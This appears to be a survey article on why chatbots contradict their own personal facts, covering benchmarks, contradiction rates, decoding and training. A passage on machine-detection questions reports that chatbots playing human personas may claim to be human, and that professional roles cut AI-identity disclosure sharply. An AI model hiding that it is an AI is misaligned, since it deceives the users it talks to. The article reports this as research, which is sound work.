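# Persona consistency in open-domain chatbots: generating or looking up personal facts

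## What does it mean for a chatbot to be consistent about itself?

An open-domain chatbot converses on any subject, whereas a task-oriented system does a specific job, such as booking a flight or handling a support request. Huang, Zhu and Gao (2020), in *Challenges in Building Intelligent Open-domain Dialog Systems*, describe the open-domain chatbot's main purpose as companionship. People ask their companions about themselves, so users will eventually ask such a chatbot about its name, age, home and work. Persona consistency means that what the chatbot says about itself does not contradict its earlier statements or the description its makers gave it.

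Early neural chatbots quickly contradicted themselves. In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) trained a network on about 62 million sentences of film subtitles to predict each line from the one before. It said it was a lawyer when asked "what is your job?" and a doctor when next asked "what do you do?" In another session it called itself Julia, a woman born on 20 July 1977. Each answer was plausible, but the program had no stored facts to base them on, and Vinyals and Le reported that questions with the same meaning could draw different answers.

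A year later, *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2016) gave a longer list of inconsistent answers, from a model trained on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation. When asked where it lived in three different ways, the model answered Los Angeles, Madrid and England. It gave its age as 16 when asked "How old are you?" and 18 when asked "What's your age?"

### Personas and personal facts

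Li and colleagues define a persona as the character that an artificial agent plays in conversation. It includes background facts, a way of using language and a style of dealing with people. Their definition also allows a persona to adapt, since an agent may need to show different sides to different listeners.

Datasets tend to use something plainer. Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018), in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, had crowdworkers invent 1,155 characters, each described in at least five short sentences. Their example profile described a vegetarian who likes swimming, whose father used to work for Ford, and who has a new job in advertising design. Pairs of workers then chatted in character to produce PersonaChat, a collection of 162,064 utterances that several later studies build on.

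Some sentences in such profiles are either true or false of a character, such as "I have four children", while others, such as "I am very shy", are a matter of degree. *Improving Factual Consistency Between a Response and Persona Facts* (2020) limits its scope to the part of a persona that factual statements can capture, but its sample profile of a 40-year-old car salesman planning a divorce still includes "i hate my job".

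A personal fact is a checkable statement about the chatbot's own identity or history, such as its name, age or home town. A personal question is one in which a user asks for a personal fact. "What is your job?" is a personal question, but "Do you enjoy it?" is not, because it asks about a feeling.

A small persona from a working system makes all this easier to follow. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Emily*, built a chatbot of that name at Huawei and gave it a table of facts about itself. These are six of its eight entries:

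| Attribute | Value |
|---|---|
| Name | Emily |
| Born country | China |
| City | Shenzhen |
| Age | Forever Young |
| Birthday | Privacy |
| Famous as | AI |

"Forever Young" is a joke in place of a number, and "Privacy" is a refusal. The table has nothing on siblings, schooling or hobbies, so within a minute or two a curious user will ask about something it doesn't cover.

### Four ways to be inconsistent

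An answer from Emily could clash with any of four things:

- The persona: the table gives Emily's city as Shenzhen, and Emily says it lives in Madrid.
- An earlier statement in the same conversation: Emily mentions two sisters and, a few minutes later, four.
- A statement in a separate conversation: Emily tells one user that it studied psychology and tells the next that it studied English literature.
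- Facts about the world: Emily correctly names Shenzhen as its city, then places Shenzhen in Japan.

Fidelity to the persona is not enough. No entry covers the sisters, so a chatbot that answers a question about them has to invent something and then stick to it. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) therefore use three scores in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*. For "prompt-to-line" consistency, a second language model marks each reply 1 or 0 for whether it fits the persona, and the score is the average. For "line-to-line" consistency, the same judge compares each reply with every earlier one and marks it 0 if it contradicts any of them. In a conversation of eleven replies, only the last ten have an earlier reply to contradict, so one contradictory reply gives a score of 0.9. For "Q&A" consistency, a language model writes questions about the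 persona, and the judge checks whether the answers implied by the conversation so far match those in the persona. A simulated patient who is supposed to avoid crowds would lose marks here for warming to large parties, even if no single reply was an open contradiction.

In *PICon*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) question a chatbot in the manner of a police interrogator. Their program has access only to the chatbot's answers, not its persona. It looks for self-contradiction (a simulated patient denies any drug allergy and later reports a severe reaction to penicillin), claims that a web search refutes (a student's degree course does not exist at the university named), and answers that change when the same question is repeated at the end of the session. In a further test, Kim and colleagues clear the conversation and ask again, so that earlier exchanges cannot explain any change in the answers.

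A chatbot that told every user it lived in Madrid could pass all of these tests even if its makers had written Shenzhen in its persona. Checking its answers against the persona would catch this error, but a chatbot that follows its persona exactly can still be wrong about the world if the persona contains a mistake.

Sometimes a chatbot's claims about itself concern how its own software works. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, ran a companion called Lita for about a month with nine colleagues. A summary of Lita's notes about itself included the claim that its conversations were changing it and making it grow. The routine that should have built up those changes had never run, because it relied on splitting entries at spaces, and Lita's entries were in Japanese, which is written without them. Only one of the nine participants agreed that the claim fitted the Lita they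 had met, but none of them could have checked it, because the evidence was in the logs and the source code.

### What counts as a contradiction

Researchers often test consistency with natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral to another. *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) applies NLI to sentences from PersonaChat. For example, mentioning "my chess tournaments" entails "i like to play chess", owning an old car is neutral to having pets, and having three sisters contradicts having four.

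A person can be both a lawyer and a doctor. Welleck and colleagues concede that claiming to be both is not strictly a logical inconsistency, but they count it as a contradiction because the same persona would be unlikely to say both things. Their reading probably matches what users find jarring, but it depends on likelihood, which can be hard to judge. According to its answers, Li and colleagues' model was born in Canada, came from England and grew up in Texas, which is unusual for a person but possible. Kim and colleagues are stricter and count only conflicts in what the chatbot asserts. Error rates from studies with different rules are therefore hard to compare.

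Welleck and colleagues also assume that every contradiction is between two sentences. Kim and colleagues found a contradiction among three statements, any two of which are compatible. A simulated person named a spouse, later said that the person of that name had died in October 2004, and later still gave the wedding date as June 2018.

Tone, personality and opinions need a different standard. Kim and colleagues exclude speaking style because people talk differently in formal and casual settings, and personality because real people combine traits that seem to conflict, like the extrovert who prefers to stay at home. Researchers who do score personality tend to do so by degree. The rating instructions in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) use a scale from 1 to 5, with 3 for mixed or borderline replies, a middle value that a fact such as Emily's city doesn't have.

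Opinions are less clear-cut, since a person may change their mind for good reasons. Users can still think less of a chatbot that changes its opinions. Song et al. (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, tested one that always opposed the user's position, and participants trusted it less than the other versions. Song et al. attribute this partly to the chatbot seeming inconsistent, because it changed its position to keep opposing the user. The disagreement itself may also explain some of the lower trust, since people feel less close to other people who disagree with them.

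For some users, the way a chatbot talks matters as much as any fact about it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of reliance on companion chatbots, quotes a user who wanted the familiar character back with its wording, emojis and "excited punctuation". After a model update changed a companion's personality, another user wrote that "the character was dead". A table like Emily's would have survived that update unchanged. Looking up facts in it can keep Emily's home town consistent but does little to preserve the way Emily talks.

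### Composing a reply and looking one up

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the text so far. Generation means producing a reply word by word from those probabilities, and decoding is the procedure that picks each word. Retrieval means finding a stored fact, passage or reply instead of generating one.

Huang and colleagues describe retrieval and generation with one formula, which chooses the candidate reply that scores highest given the user's message and the conversation. In retrieval, the candidates are a finite collection of replies that somebody wrote earlier, while in generation they are every possible string of words. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives about 10<sup>47</sup> strings of ten words, which is why a generator can respond to anything. Those possible strings include both "I live in Shenzhen" and "I live in Madrid", and both are good English.

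Retrieval alone does not make a chatbot consistent. The retrieval models that Zhang and colleagues tested could reply with any utterance in the training data, and those utterances came from people playing hundreds of different characters. Retrieving from a store that describes only one character helps. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) combines retrieval with generation by giving stored text to a language model, which writes the reply. Consistency then also depends on whether the model keeps to the retrieved text.

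Wang and colleagues do not use the generator for personal questions. They store each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Emily, city, Shenzhen). The triples form a knowledge graph, in which the subjects and objects are nodes and the relations are the links between them. Emily's graph holds 187,116 triples, but only a tiny fraction are about Emily because the graph also covers celebrities.

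Knowledge-graph question answering (KGQA) is the task of answering a question in ordinary language by finding the right node in a graph. For "Which city do you live in?", the program starts at Emily, follows the link for city and arrives at Shenzhen. Before that, a routing step classifies each user message and sends it to the component meant to answer it. Emily sends personal questions to the graph and everything else to the generator.

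Triples make contradictions easier to spot as well. Welleck and colleagues had annotators attach a triple to each of 10,832 persona sentences, so that "I have a pet dog" became (i, have_pet, dog). A classifier that read the sentences labelled 92.45% of the most carefully checked test pairs correctly, and one that read the triples reached 99.69%. The second figure overstates the advantage of triples, because the labels were derived from them. Even so, the gap suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the many ways people word a fact.

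A common measure for systems that choose among candidates is hits@k, the share of test items for which a correct answer is among the system's top k choices. A hits@1 score means little without the number of candidates. Zhang and colleagues report hits@1 for picking the true next reply from 20 candidates, where random guessing would score 5%. Wang and colleagues report hits@1, hits@3 and hits@10 for finding the right node among 59,672, where random guessing would almost never succeed.

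### Why the matter counts

The usual argument for consistency is that users' trust depends on it. Huang and colleagues call consistent behaviour crucial to winning a user's long-term confidence, and Abdulhai and colleagues warn that lapses can undermine it. Both groups assume this without measuring it. Song et al. measured trust in an experiment, but they studied opinions rather than personal facts.

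The damage from inconsistency is easier to trace when language models simulate people such as patients, students or survey respondents. Abdulhai and colleagues describe a simulated patient with depression who becomes cheerful after a single exchange. A counselling program trained on such patients could wrongly learn that one kind remark cures depression. A simulated survey respondent who gives two different ages also spoils the data, and the error may go unnoticed.

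People also ask personal questions to find out whether they are talking to a machine. *RealityTest* (2026) asked 784 people in 49 countries what they would say to find out, and 18% of the replies were questions about the other party's identity or life, such as "Are you married?" A chatbot playing a human character can answer such a question consistently with its persona and still mislead the person who asked. It may even claim to be human. A professional role alone can make models less likely to disclose that they are AI. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), models acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8% of replies when they had no such role and in 36.2% when they had one. Emily's table has an entry for this purpose, "Famous as: AI", but it helps only if the chatbot looks up the answer there.

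## How often do chatbots contradict their own personal facts?

Published contradiction rates range from about 1% of the facts a chatbot states to nearly half of its answers. The rates vary partly because the chatbots differ, and partly because researchers defined contradictions differently and some tried harder to provoke them.

### Ratings and multiple choice

Zhang and colleagues had crowdworkers rate their chat partner's overall consistency from 1 to 5 after a short conversation. The example of inconsistency was saying "I have a dog" and then "I have no pets." People playing PersonaChat characters averaged 4.36, a generator given a persona averaged 3.14, and one without a persona averaged 2.98. Each average rests on about 100 conversations, and individual ratings varied widely, so chance could easily explain the gap between the two generators, but the gap between either generator and people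 is much too large to be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models could pick the true reply from 20 candidates. One retrieval model did so 31.8% of the time without a persona and 50.9% with one. They suspected that models could do this by matching words, so they had other workers rewrite every persona, turning "My father worked for Ford" into "My dad worked in the car industry". With the rewritten personas, the same model picked the true reply only 35.4% of the time, which suggests that much of the gain had come from shared words. The test also counts all wrong choices equally, so a chatbot whose persona owns a dog loses as much for choosing a harmless remark about the weather as for saying it has no pets.

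Welleck and colleagues built a test to distinguish these mistakes. They took replies from PersonaChat that state a fact in the speaker's persona and added 30 other candidates to each: ten that express the same fact, ten that contradict it and ten chosen at random. The chatbot ranks all 31, and its score is the share of items in which it ranks a contradiction first. In one item, a chatbot whose persona included "i love country music" ranked first a reply saying that it did not like country. Random ranking would put a contradiction first about 32% of the time, and the chatbot they tested did no better on items about possessions, at 32.5%.

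About a third of the candidates are deliberate contradictions, so the test measures how well a chatbot avoids choosing them. To see how often contradictions occur in conversation, Welleck and colleagues had people hold 100 chats with the same chatbot and mark each of its lines. People marked 23% of the lines as contradicting the persona or something the chatbot had said earlier, and 24% as consistent with the persona, so just over half were presumably unrelated to it.

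### Finding contradictions automatically

A later study found a much lower rate. In *I like fish, especially dolphins*, Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) paid workers to talk to a range of chatbots and mark any self-contradiction. One chatbot called itself "a stay at home mom", then said it didn't have any children yet when asked how many it had. The workers marked 381 contradictions in 8,933 utterances (4.3%) across 764 conversations. This may overstate the rate in ordinary use, because the researchers told some workers to goad the chatbots into contradicting themselves. The study also used different chatbots from Welleck and colleagues', and three more people checked each conversation, which probably removed doubtful cases.

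Nie and colleagues mainly wanted a program that could mark contradictions automatically. To create training data, they had workers continue existing human conversations with a line that contradicted something said earlier. The resulting 17,713 contradictory dialogues became the core of a dataset called DECODE. Their best detector pairs a speaker's newest message with each of that speaker's earlier messages and runs an NLI model on every pair. It flags the message if the highest probability of contradiction exceeds 0.5.

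This detector was right 93.19% of the time on an evenly balanced set of written dialogues and 84.69% of the time on a balanced set of conversations with chatbots. A simpler version that read the whole conversation at once did better on the written dialogues (96.85%) but much worse on the chatbot ones (70.03%). To find out why, Nie and colleagues deleted the earlier lines that the last line contradicted, so that no contradiction remained. The simpler version gave the correct answer in only 34.4% of these cases, against 78.4% for the detector that compares lines in pairs. The simpler version had apparently learned to flag sentences that sound deliberately contradictory, even when they contradict nothing earlier in the conversation.

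Any detector looks more accurate on a balanced test set than in real conversations, where contradictions are rare. In the unfiltered chatbot conversations, the better detector found about 280 of the 381 contradictions (74%) but also raised about 900 false alarms, so only 24% of the messages it flagged were contradictions. It is more useful for comparing chatbots than for counting their errors, because its average score for each chatbot correlated at 0.81 with the contradiction rate that people found.

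A detector of this kind also has no access to the persona, so it can miss lines that contradict it. When Abdulhai and colleagues had pairs of language models hold open conversations, Llama-8B-Instruct, a small open model, scored 0.992 for agreement with its own earlier lines but only 0.619 for agreement with its persona. Mistral-7B, a model of similar size, scored 0.984 and 0.955.

In these conversations, the language model that judged the replies agreed with human raters 94% of the time on whether lines contradicted each other and 75% of the time on whether they contradicted the persona. It agreed with them only 50% of the time on the score based on questions and answers, so that score is of little use for judging this kind of conversation.

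### Fifty linked questions

The most demanding test so far is the interrogation by Kim and colleagues. A program first asks the chatbot ten questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs and circumstances, about facts such as birth year, occupation and children. It then asks forty more, each building on the answers so far. For example, a chatbot that claims to teach at a university may have to name a course, then say whether the post is full-time. When the program looks up a place or institution on the web, it asks the chatbot to confirm that the search found the right one. It ends by repeating the first ten questions.

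Kim and colleagues questioned eight groups of "persona agents", chatbots that play a described person, with ten personas in each group. They also questioned 63 people, who answered as themselves.

Character.ai is a commercial service, and the personas tested there were real public figures. Consistent LLM is a Llama model that Abdulhai and colleagues fine-tuned, or trained further, to be more consistent. OpenCharacter is another fine-tuned model. The remaining five groups ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which received a persona in its prompt or retrieved parts of one. Their personas came from different collections. For example, Twin 2K 500 draws on real people's answers to more than 500 questions, while Nemotron consists of invented people who match national statistics.

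For each persona, Kim and colleagues calculate two shares. Cooperativeness (C) is the share of questions that get a substantive answer, so "I don't know" and "I'd rather not say" both lower it. Non-contradiction (N) is the share of answers, counted after the first substantive one, that do not conflict with anything said before. Internal consistency is their harmonic mean:

Internal consistency = 2 × C × N / (C + N)

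The table gives the average scores and the agreement when the program repeated the opening questions at the end of the session or in a new one. "Descriptive Personas" are profiles by Ang Li and others.

| Group | Non-contradiction | Cooperativeness | Internal consistency | Repeat, same session | Repeat, new session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.94 | – |
| Nemotron | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
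| Human Simulacra | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Character.ai | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| DeepPersona | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Descriptive Personas | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Twin 2K 500 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.59 |

Consistent LLM scores slightly higher than people on non-contradiction, 0.96 to 0.94, but it gave a substantive answer to only one question in five, so it had few chances to contradict itself. An ordinary average of its two scores would be 0.58, while the harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower score, is about 0.33. The table has 0.31 because Kim and colleagues calculated the score for each persona before averaging. For people, whose two scores are close together, both methods give 0.90.

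The penalty doesn't distinguish between dodging a question and declining it for a good reason. If someone asked Emily for its birthday, the stored answer "Privacy" would count as evasion. A chatbot whose persona has few details can also raise its cooperativeness by inventing more, if it remembers them.

People contradicted themselves in about 6% of their answers about their own lives, so a perfect score is not a sensible target. Four of the five Gemini groups contradicted themselves less often than people, but scored lower on internal consistency because they answered fewer questions. Character.ai answered nearly as readily as people did, but about a quarter of its answers contradicted earlier ones. OpenCharacter did badly at both answering questions and avoiding contradictions, with contradictions in 46% of the answers that were counted.

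Some contradictions were obvious, such as a "retired school librarian" who later claimed to work at an elementary school. Others appear only when three statements are considered together, like the spouse who died before the wedding, so a detector that compares pairs of statements would miss them. Kim and colleagues' judge can catch them because it compares each answer with the whole conversation before it.

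The web checks are harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues again take a harmonic mean, here of the share of claims that the evidence didn't refute and the share of answers that contained a checkable claim. Character.ai scored highest at 0.71 and people scored 0.66, even though the web refuted about a fifth of Character.ai's claims and only a twentieth of people's. Character.ai scored well because it made so many checkable claims, whereas people's memories often can't be looked up. The share of claims refuted is therefore a better guide to accuracy than the combined score.

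### Asking the same question again

When asked the ten opening questions again, Character.ai gave matching answers to fewer than half, even though its earlier answers were still in the conversation. In the weakest groups, even basic facts changed, including a birth year that went from 1999 to 1944.

People also scored below 1 here, partly because some replied "I already answered that", which the judge counted as a mismatch. Irrelevant replies probably lowered the scores of Consistent LLM and OpenCharacter in the same way, so their score of 0.14 may reflect evasion as well as changed facts.

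Starting a new conversation helped Character.ai only a little. Its agreement between sessions was 0.55, compared with 0.92 for DeepPersona, so the length of the conversation was probably not the main cause of its contradictions.

Chance could also cause contradictions, because these systems by default pick each word partly at random. Kim and colleagues repeated the between-session test with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable word, and shuffled the order of the questions. They could not do this with Character.ai, which does not expose its settings. The five Gemini groups improved by 0.01 to 0.05, which is well within the variation between personas. Consistent LLM fell from 0.31 to 0.15 and OpenCharacter from 0.59 to 0.40. Under greedy decoding the same text should produce the same reply, so the order of the questions alone must have changed many answers, which would not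 happen with a birth year looked up in a table.

Kim and colleagues also interviewed one persona from each group about a single subject. When they asked only about education, the Character.ai persona's internal consistency dropped from 0.75 to 0.49. The questions went beyond its profile, so it improvised details and then contradicted them. The Nemotron persona, which had a broader profile, barely changed (0.96 to 0.93). With only one persona per group, this is only a hint, but it fits the idea that contradictions begin when questions go beyond the written facts.

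### How far to trust the ranking

The three groups with the best overall scores all used prompting or retrieval, and the two worst were fine-tuned models. This doesn't establish that giving a model its facts works better than training it to stay in character, because the underlying models also differ. Consistent LLM is built on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, while the prompted groups all used Gemini 3 Flash, which is much more capable.

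Ten personas per group is also a small sample, and internal consistency varied considerably within most groups. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family as the model behind five of the groups. Its agreement with human annotators was nearly as high as their agreement with one another (0.83 against 0.89, where 1 is perfect), but that check covered only four interviews. The 63 people were mostly in their twenties to forties and disproportionately Korean, because participants recruited one another. These limitations cast little doubt on the largest gaps, such as Character.ai's poor agreement with itself, but small differences between the Gemini groups mean little.

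### Longer conversations

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 find that chatbots lose their personas as a conversation goes on. In *OSPD*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on dialogues from novels. Its score for agreement with the character's profile fell from 82.0 in 10-turn conversations to 60.0 in 60-turn ones. The model was given only a short summary with the character's name and main traits, so it had to guess or remember everything else.

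Models can also lose track of personal facts when the persona description is still available to them. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, play eight fictional characters in conversations of more than 100 rounds. Every conversation fitted within the models' input limits, so the character description was never cut off. The models still got worse at showing knowledge of the character's background, matching its speaking style and staying in character. The decline was steeper when users wanted practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan, than when they asked about the character. Over time the replies came to resemble those of the same model with no persona. A language model did the scoring here too, and its agreement with one of the researchers was good but not close (0.65, where 1 is perfect).

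Measures of this "drift" don't always concern facts. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) asks a simulated client the same questions before and during a conversation, converts the answers to lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how far apart those lists are. The questions are about concerns, emotions and motivations, which may reasonably change as someone receives advice. The method would also suit personal facts poorly, because "I live in Shenzhen" and "I live in Madrid" are similar sentences and their numbers would probably be close together.

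### When the model has a full record

Simulated patients with medical records to work from have the lowest error rates. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026), a language model checked 8,210 medical details that simulated patients mentioned. It judged 96.6% accurate and 1.1% inaccurate, and found no support in the patient's profile for the remaining 2.3%. The model agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

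*GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) reports a similar figure. Two senior physicians compared 32 conversations with the records of the real patients being simulated, and judged 96.9% of the simulated patients' turns factually consistent. Half of the conversations used deliberately difficult patients, who were disoriented or poor at recalling their history.

These results are hard to compare with Kim and colleagues' because here a simulated patient's answers are compared with its record, and the conversation mostly stays on subjects the record covers. A doctor will ask about allergies and medication, but a companion chatbot's user may ask where it went to school, who its best friend was and what became of her. A simulated patient's record would be little help with those questions.

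## Why does generation fail on facts the model has been given?

A language model can contradict a persona in its input because the persona makes some replies more probable than others but doesn't rule any out.

### The probability of a reply

In the usual set-up, a program joins the persona and the conversation so far into one text, and the model continues it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Personalized Dialogue Generation via Order-Insensitive Representation Regularization*, express this as a formula. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its words, each of which depends on the persona, the history and the words before it:

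p(reply | persona, history) = p(w<sub>1</sub> | persona, history) × p(w<sub>2</sub> | persona, history, w<sub>1</sub>) × … × p(w<sub>n</sub> | persona, history, w<sub>1</sub>, …, w<sub>n−1</sub>)

Here w<sub>1</sub> to w<sub>n</sub> are the words of the reply, and the vertical bar means "given".

Suppose a user asks Emily where it lives, and a generator answers instead of the fact table. In this invented example, the generator gives "I" a probability of 0.6, "live" 0.8 and "in" 0.95, and for the next word it gives "Shenzhen" 0.9 and "Madrid" 0.02. "I live in Shenzhen" then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.41, and "I live in Madrid" about 0.009. The two replies differ in a single factor, which the model calculates in the same way as the others. Nothing in the formula marks the city as fixed, even though changing it would make the reply wrong, while changing "live in"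 to "am based in" would not.

The probability of "Madrid" can't fall to zero either. The network gives every word in its vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The probability is always above zero, however low the score. Li and colleagues' Twitter model worked this way, and so do today's language models.

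### Picking a word

"Lack of control over decoding" means the persona shifts these probabilities, but no step checks the chosen word against the persona. The usual filters don't check it either. Chen and colleagues' models kept only the most probable words, up to a combined probability of 0.9. If "Shenzhen" had probability 0.7, "Beijing" 0.2 and "Madrid" 0.05, this filter would remove "Madrid" but keep "Beijing", and Emily would claim to live in Beijing 22% of the time.

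Picking words partly at random keeps a chatbot's conversation varied, but variety doesn't help when someone asks for its home town. If each new conversation has a 0.9 probability of producing the right city, the probability that five conversations all produce it is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.59, and for ten it is about 0.35. To have a 95% chance of five right answers, Emily would need about a 99% chance of being right in each conversation. This assumes that the conversations are independent. Within one conversation, the first answer becomes part of the history and makes the same answer more likely next time, whether or not it was right.

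A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two cities become 0.988 and 0.012, and the program gives the right city in all five conversations about 94% of the time. At a temperature of 0, which is greedy decoding, the program always picks the more probable city. That would solve Emily's problem, but if "Madrid" were the more probable word, the program would answer "Madrid" in every conversation.

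Even a temperature of 0 does not guarantee identical answers from a shared server. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how many users' requests the server is processing together. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also finds that the number of requests in a batch and the type and number of chips can change a model's responses. Differences this small should matter only when two words are almost equally probable. They are unlikely to change a city with a probability of 0.9, but they could easily change how many sisters Emily says it has, since its persona doesn't mention any.

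### Many speakers with different facts

The wrong cities' probability comes from the training data. Li and colleagues' Twitter snippets came from about 74,000 people living in different places. They describe the most probable reply as a "consensus response" of everyone in the data. A consensus is fine for "How are you?" but makes no sense for "Where do you live?" The most common answer may also vary with the question's wording, which probably explains why rewording it changed the model's answer.

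Li and colleagues tried to distinguish the speakers by learning a list of numbers to represent each one. Speakers who write alike get similar numbers, so the model can guess missing facts about one speaker from what similar speakers have said. If one British-sounding speaker has said that they live in the UK, the model becomes more likely to give that answer for another who has never been asked. This is a sensible way to guess where a stranger lives, but a chatbot that has to state its own home town may give a likely one instead.

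Later models learned from a much wider range of characters. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, point out that the training text includes novels, screenplays, biographies and interviews, and that a model can draw on all these characters as it continues a conversation. A five-sentence persona leaves out most facts about a person's life, and the model may fill them in from these characters.

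### What training penalises

Training on conversations makes the human reply in each example more probable. The standard loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, appears in Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*:

Loss = −[log p(w<sub>1</sub> | context) + log p(w<sub>2</sub> | context, w<sub>1</sub>) + … + log p(w<sub>n</sub> | context, w<sub>1</sub>, …, w<sub>n−1</sub>)]

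The context is the persona plus the history, and the words are those the human wrote. Suppose the human wrote "I live in Shenzhen" and the model gave "Shenzhen" a probability of 0.5. That word adds 0.69 to the loss whether the other half of the probability went to "China", which is also true of Emily, or to "Madrid", which is false. The formula has no term for contradiction, so it penalises a contradictory word no more than any other word the human didn't write.

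Researchers measure the effect with perplexity, which is lower for text when a model assigns its words higher probabilities. The perplexity of a single word is 1 divided by its probability, so a word with probability 0.1 has a perplexity of 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely words. The perplexity of a whole reply is 1 divided by the geometric mean of its word probabilities.

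Li, Roller and colleagues trained a model whose perplexity on human replies, 11.4, matched the best models of the time. They then gave it sentences from the Dialogue NLI data and measured the perplexity of possible replies. Contradictory replies averaged 12.5 and neutral replies 36.7. The model assigned a higher probability to the neutral reply than to the contradictory one only 18% of the time.

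Neutral replies are often off the subject, so it is partly reasonable for a model to give them a low probability. A fairer comparison uses replies that express the same fact in different words, and the model ranked these above contradictions only 41% of the time. Li, Roller and colleagues think this happens because contradictions share many words with the sentence they contradict. A model that has learned to reuse words from the conversation can give such a reply a high probability even when one number is wrong. In one example, after a speaker mentioned working in real estate for 12 years, a near copy of that sentence with "fifteen years" had a perplexity of 3.1, while a correct paraphrase with "12 years" had 3.9.

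### Three chatbots that preferred contradictions

Kim, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Will I Sound Like Me?*, ran Welleck and colleagues' 31-candidate test on three generators that had a persona in their input, and ranked the candidates by perplexity. One of the three, Blender, was then among the best open-domain chatbots. The table shows how often each kind of reply ranked first, compared with random ranking.

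| Model | Contradiction | Reply with the same fact | Actual human reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlSeq2Seq | 46.3% | 27.9% | 7.9% |
| TransferTransfo | 46.5% | 26.4% | 11.1% |
| Blender | 42.4% | 27.3% | 18.8% |
| Random ranking | 32.3% | 32.3% | 3.2% |

All three models found the human reply more often than expected by chance, so they had learned something about conversation. But they also ranked a contradictory reply first more often than expected by chance.

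To find out why models ranked contradictory replies first, Kim, Kim and Kim compared the perplexity of individual words. The words that contradicted the persona had an average perplexity of 106.7, while the corresponding words in the human replies, which agreed with the persona, averaged 280.1. In one item, the persona was a blonde girl with short hair. The human reply said that her hair was "blonde", which had a perplexity of 461.6, or a probability of about 0.2%. The top-ranked reply said "Mine is brown", where "brown" had a perplexity of 17.25, or a probability of nearly 6%. Kim, Kim and Kim conclude that the models behaved more like plain language models than like models with a persona.

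The comparison probably exaggerates the problem. It covers only cases in which the model had already given the contradictory reply the lowest perplexity of all 31, so the reply's words were bound to look probable. Also, almost any next word after "What color is your hair? Mine is" will be a colour, whereas "I have really short hair and it is" could continue in many ways. Comparing "blonde" with "brown" at the same point in the same sentence would be a cleaner test. But the ranking results don't depend on this comparison, and they show that the persona had too little influence to outweigh common phrasing.

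### Wording and order

A model processes a persona's facts as a sequence, so rearranging the sentences can change the reply even though the facts are the same. Chen and colleagues trained two small models, GPT-2 and BART, on PersonaChat and tried every order of the persona sentences for each test item (120 orders for five sentences). They scored each reply by its word overlap with the human reply, then averaged the best scores across items and, separately, the worst. GPT-2's average was 16.79 with the best orders and 11.85 with the worst, a drop of 29.4%. BART's fell from 28.17 to 4.73, a drop of 83.2%.

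These are extremes, and the models also picked their words partly at random, so the best and worst of 120 attempts would differ somewhat even if order had no effect. When Chen and colleagues randomly shuffled the sentences 100 times and scored the whole test set each time, the average typically moved by about 0.1 points or less. Order seems to change individual replies much more than average performance, which still matters to a user who gets a bad reply. Overlap with a human reply is also only a rough guide to consistency, since "I have two sisters" and "I have four sisters" share most of their words.

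Larger models still have this problem. *Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2025) cites evidence that large language models do better when the relevant part of the persona comes early in the prompt, and proposes reordering the persona's sentences accordingly. The PICon interrogations showed that the order of a user's questions also matters.

### Facts that drop out of the input

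A model can stay consistent with a statement only if the statement is in its input or was firmly learned in training. Li and colleagues trained their model on Twitter snippets three turns long, so it never learned to stay consistent with something said ten minutes earlier. If the input leaves out an earlier answer, the model in effect answers the next question in a new conversation, and the 0.9<sup>5</sup> calculation then applies within a single chat.

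Models now accept far longer inputs, but Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that personas faded even when the whole conversation fitted in the input. Shanahan and colleagues' explanation is that a model continues the role it has played so far, and the persona description is only the start of that role. As the conversation grows, it adds to the description and may override it. If a user keeps asking for recipes, the conversation becomes a long record of a helpful assistant, and a few lines about a retired sailor carry less weight.

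### Facts nobody wrote down

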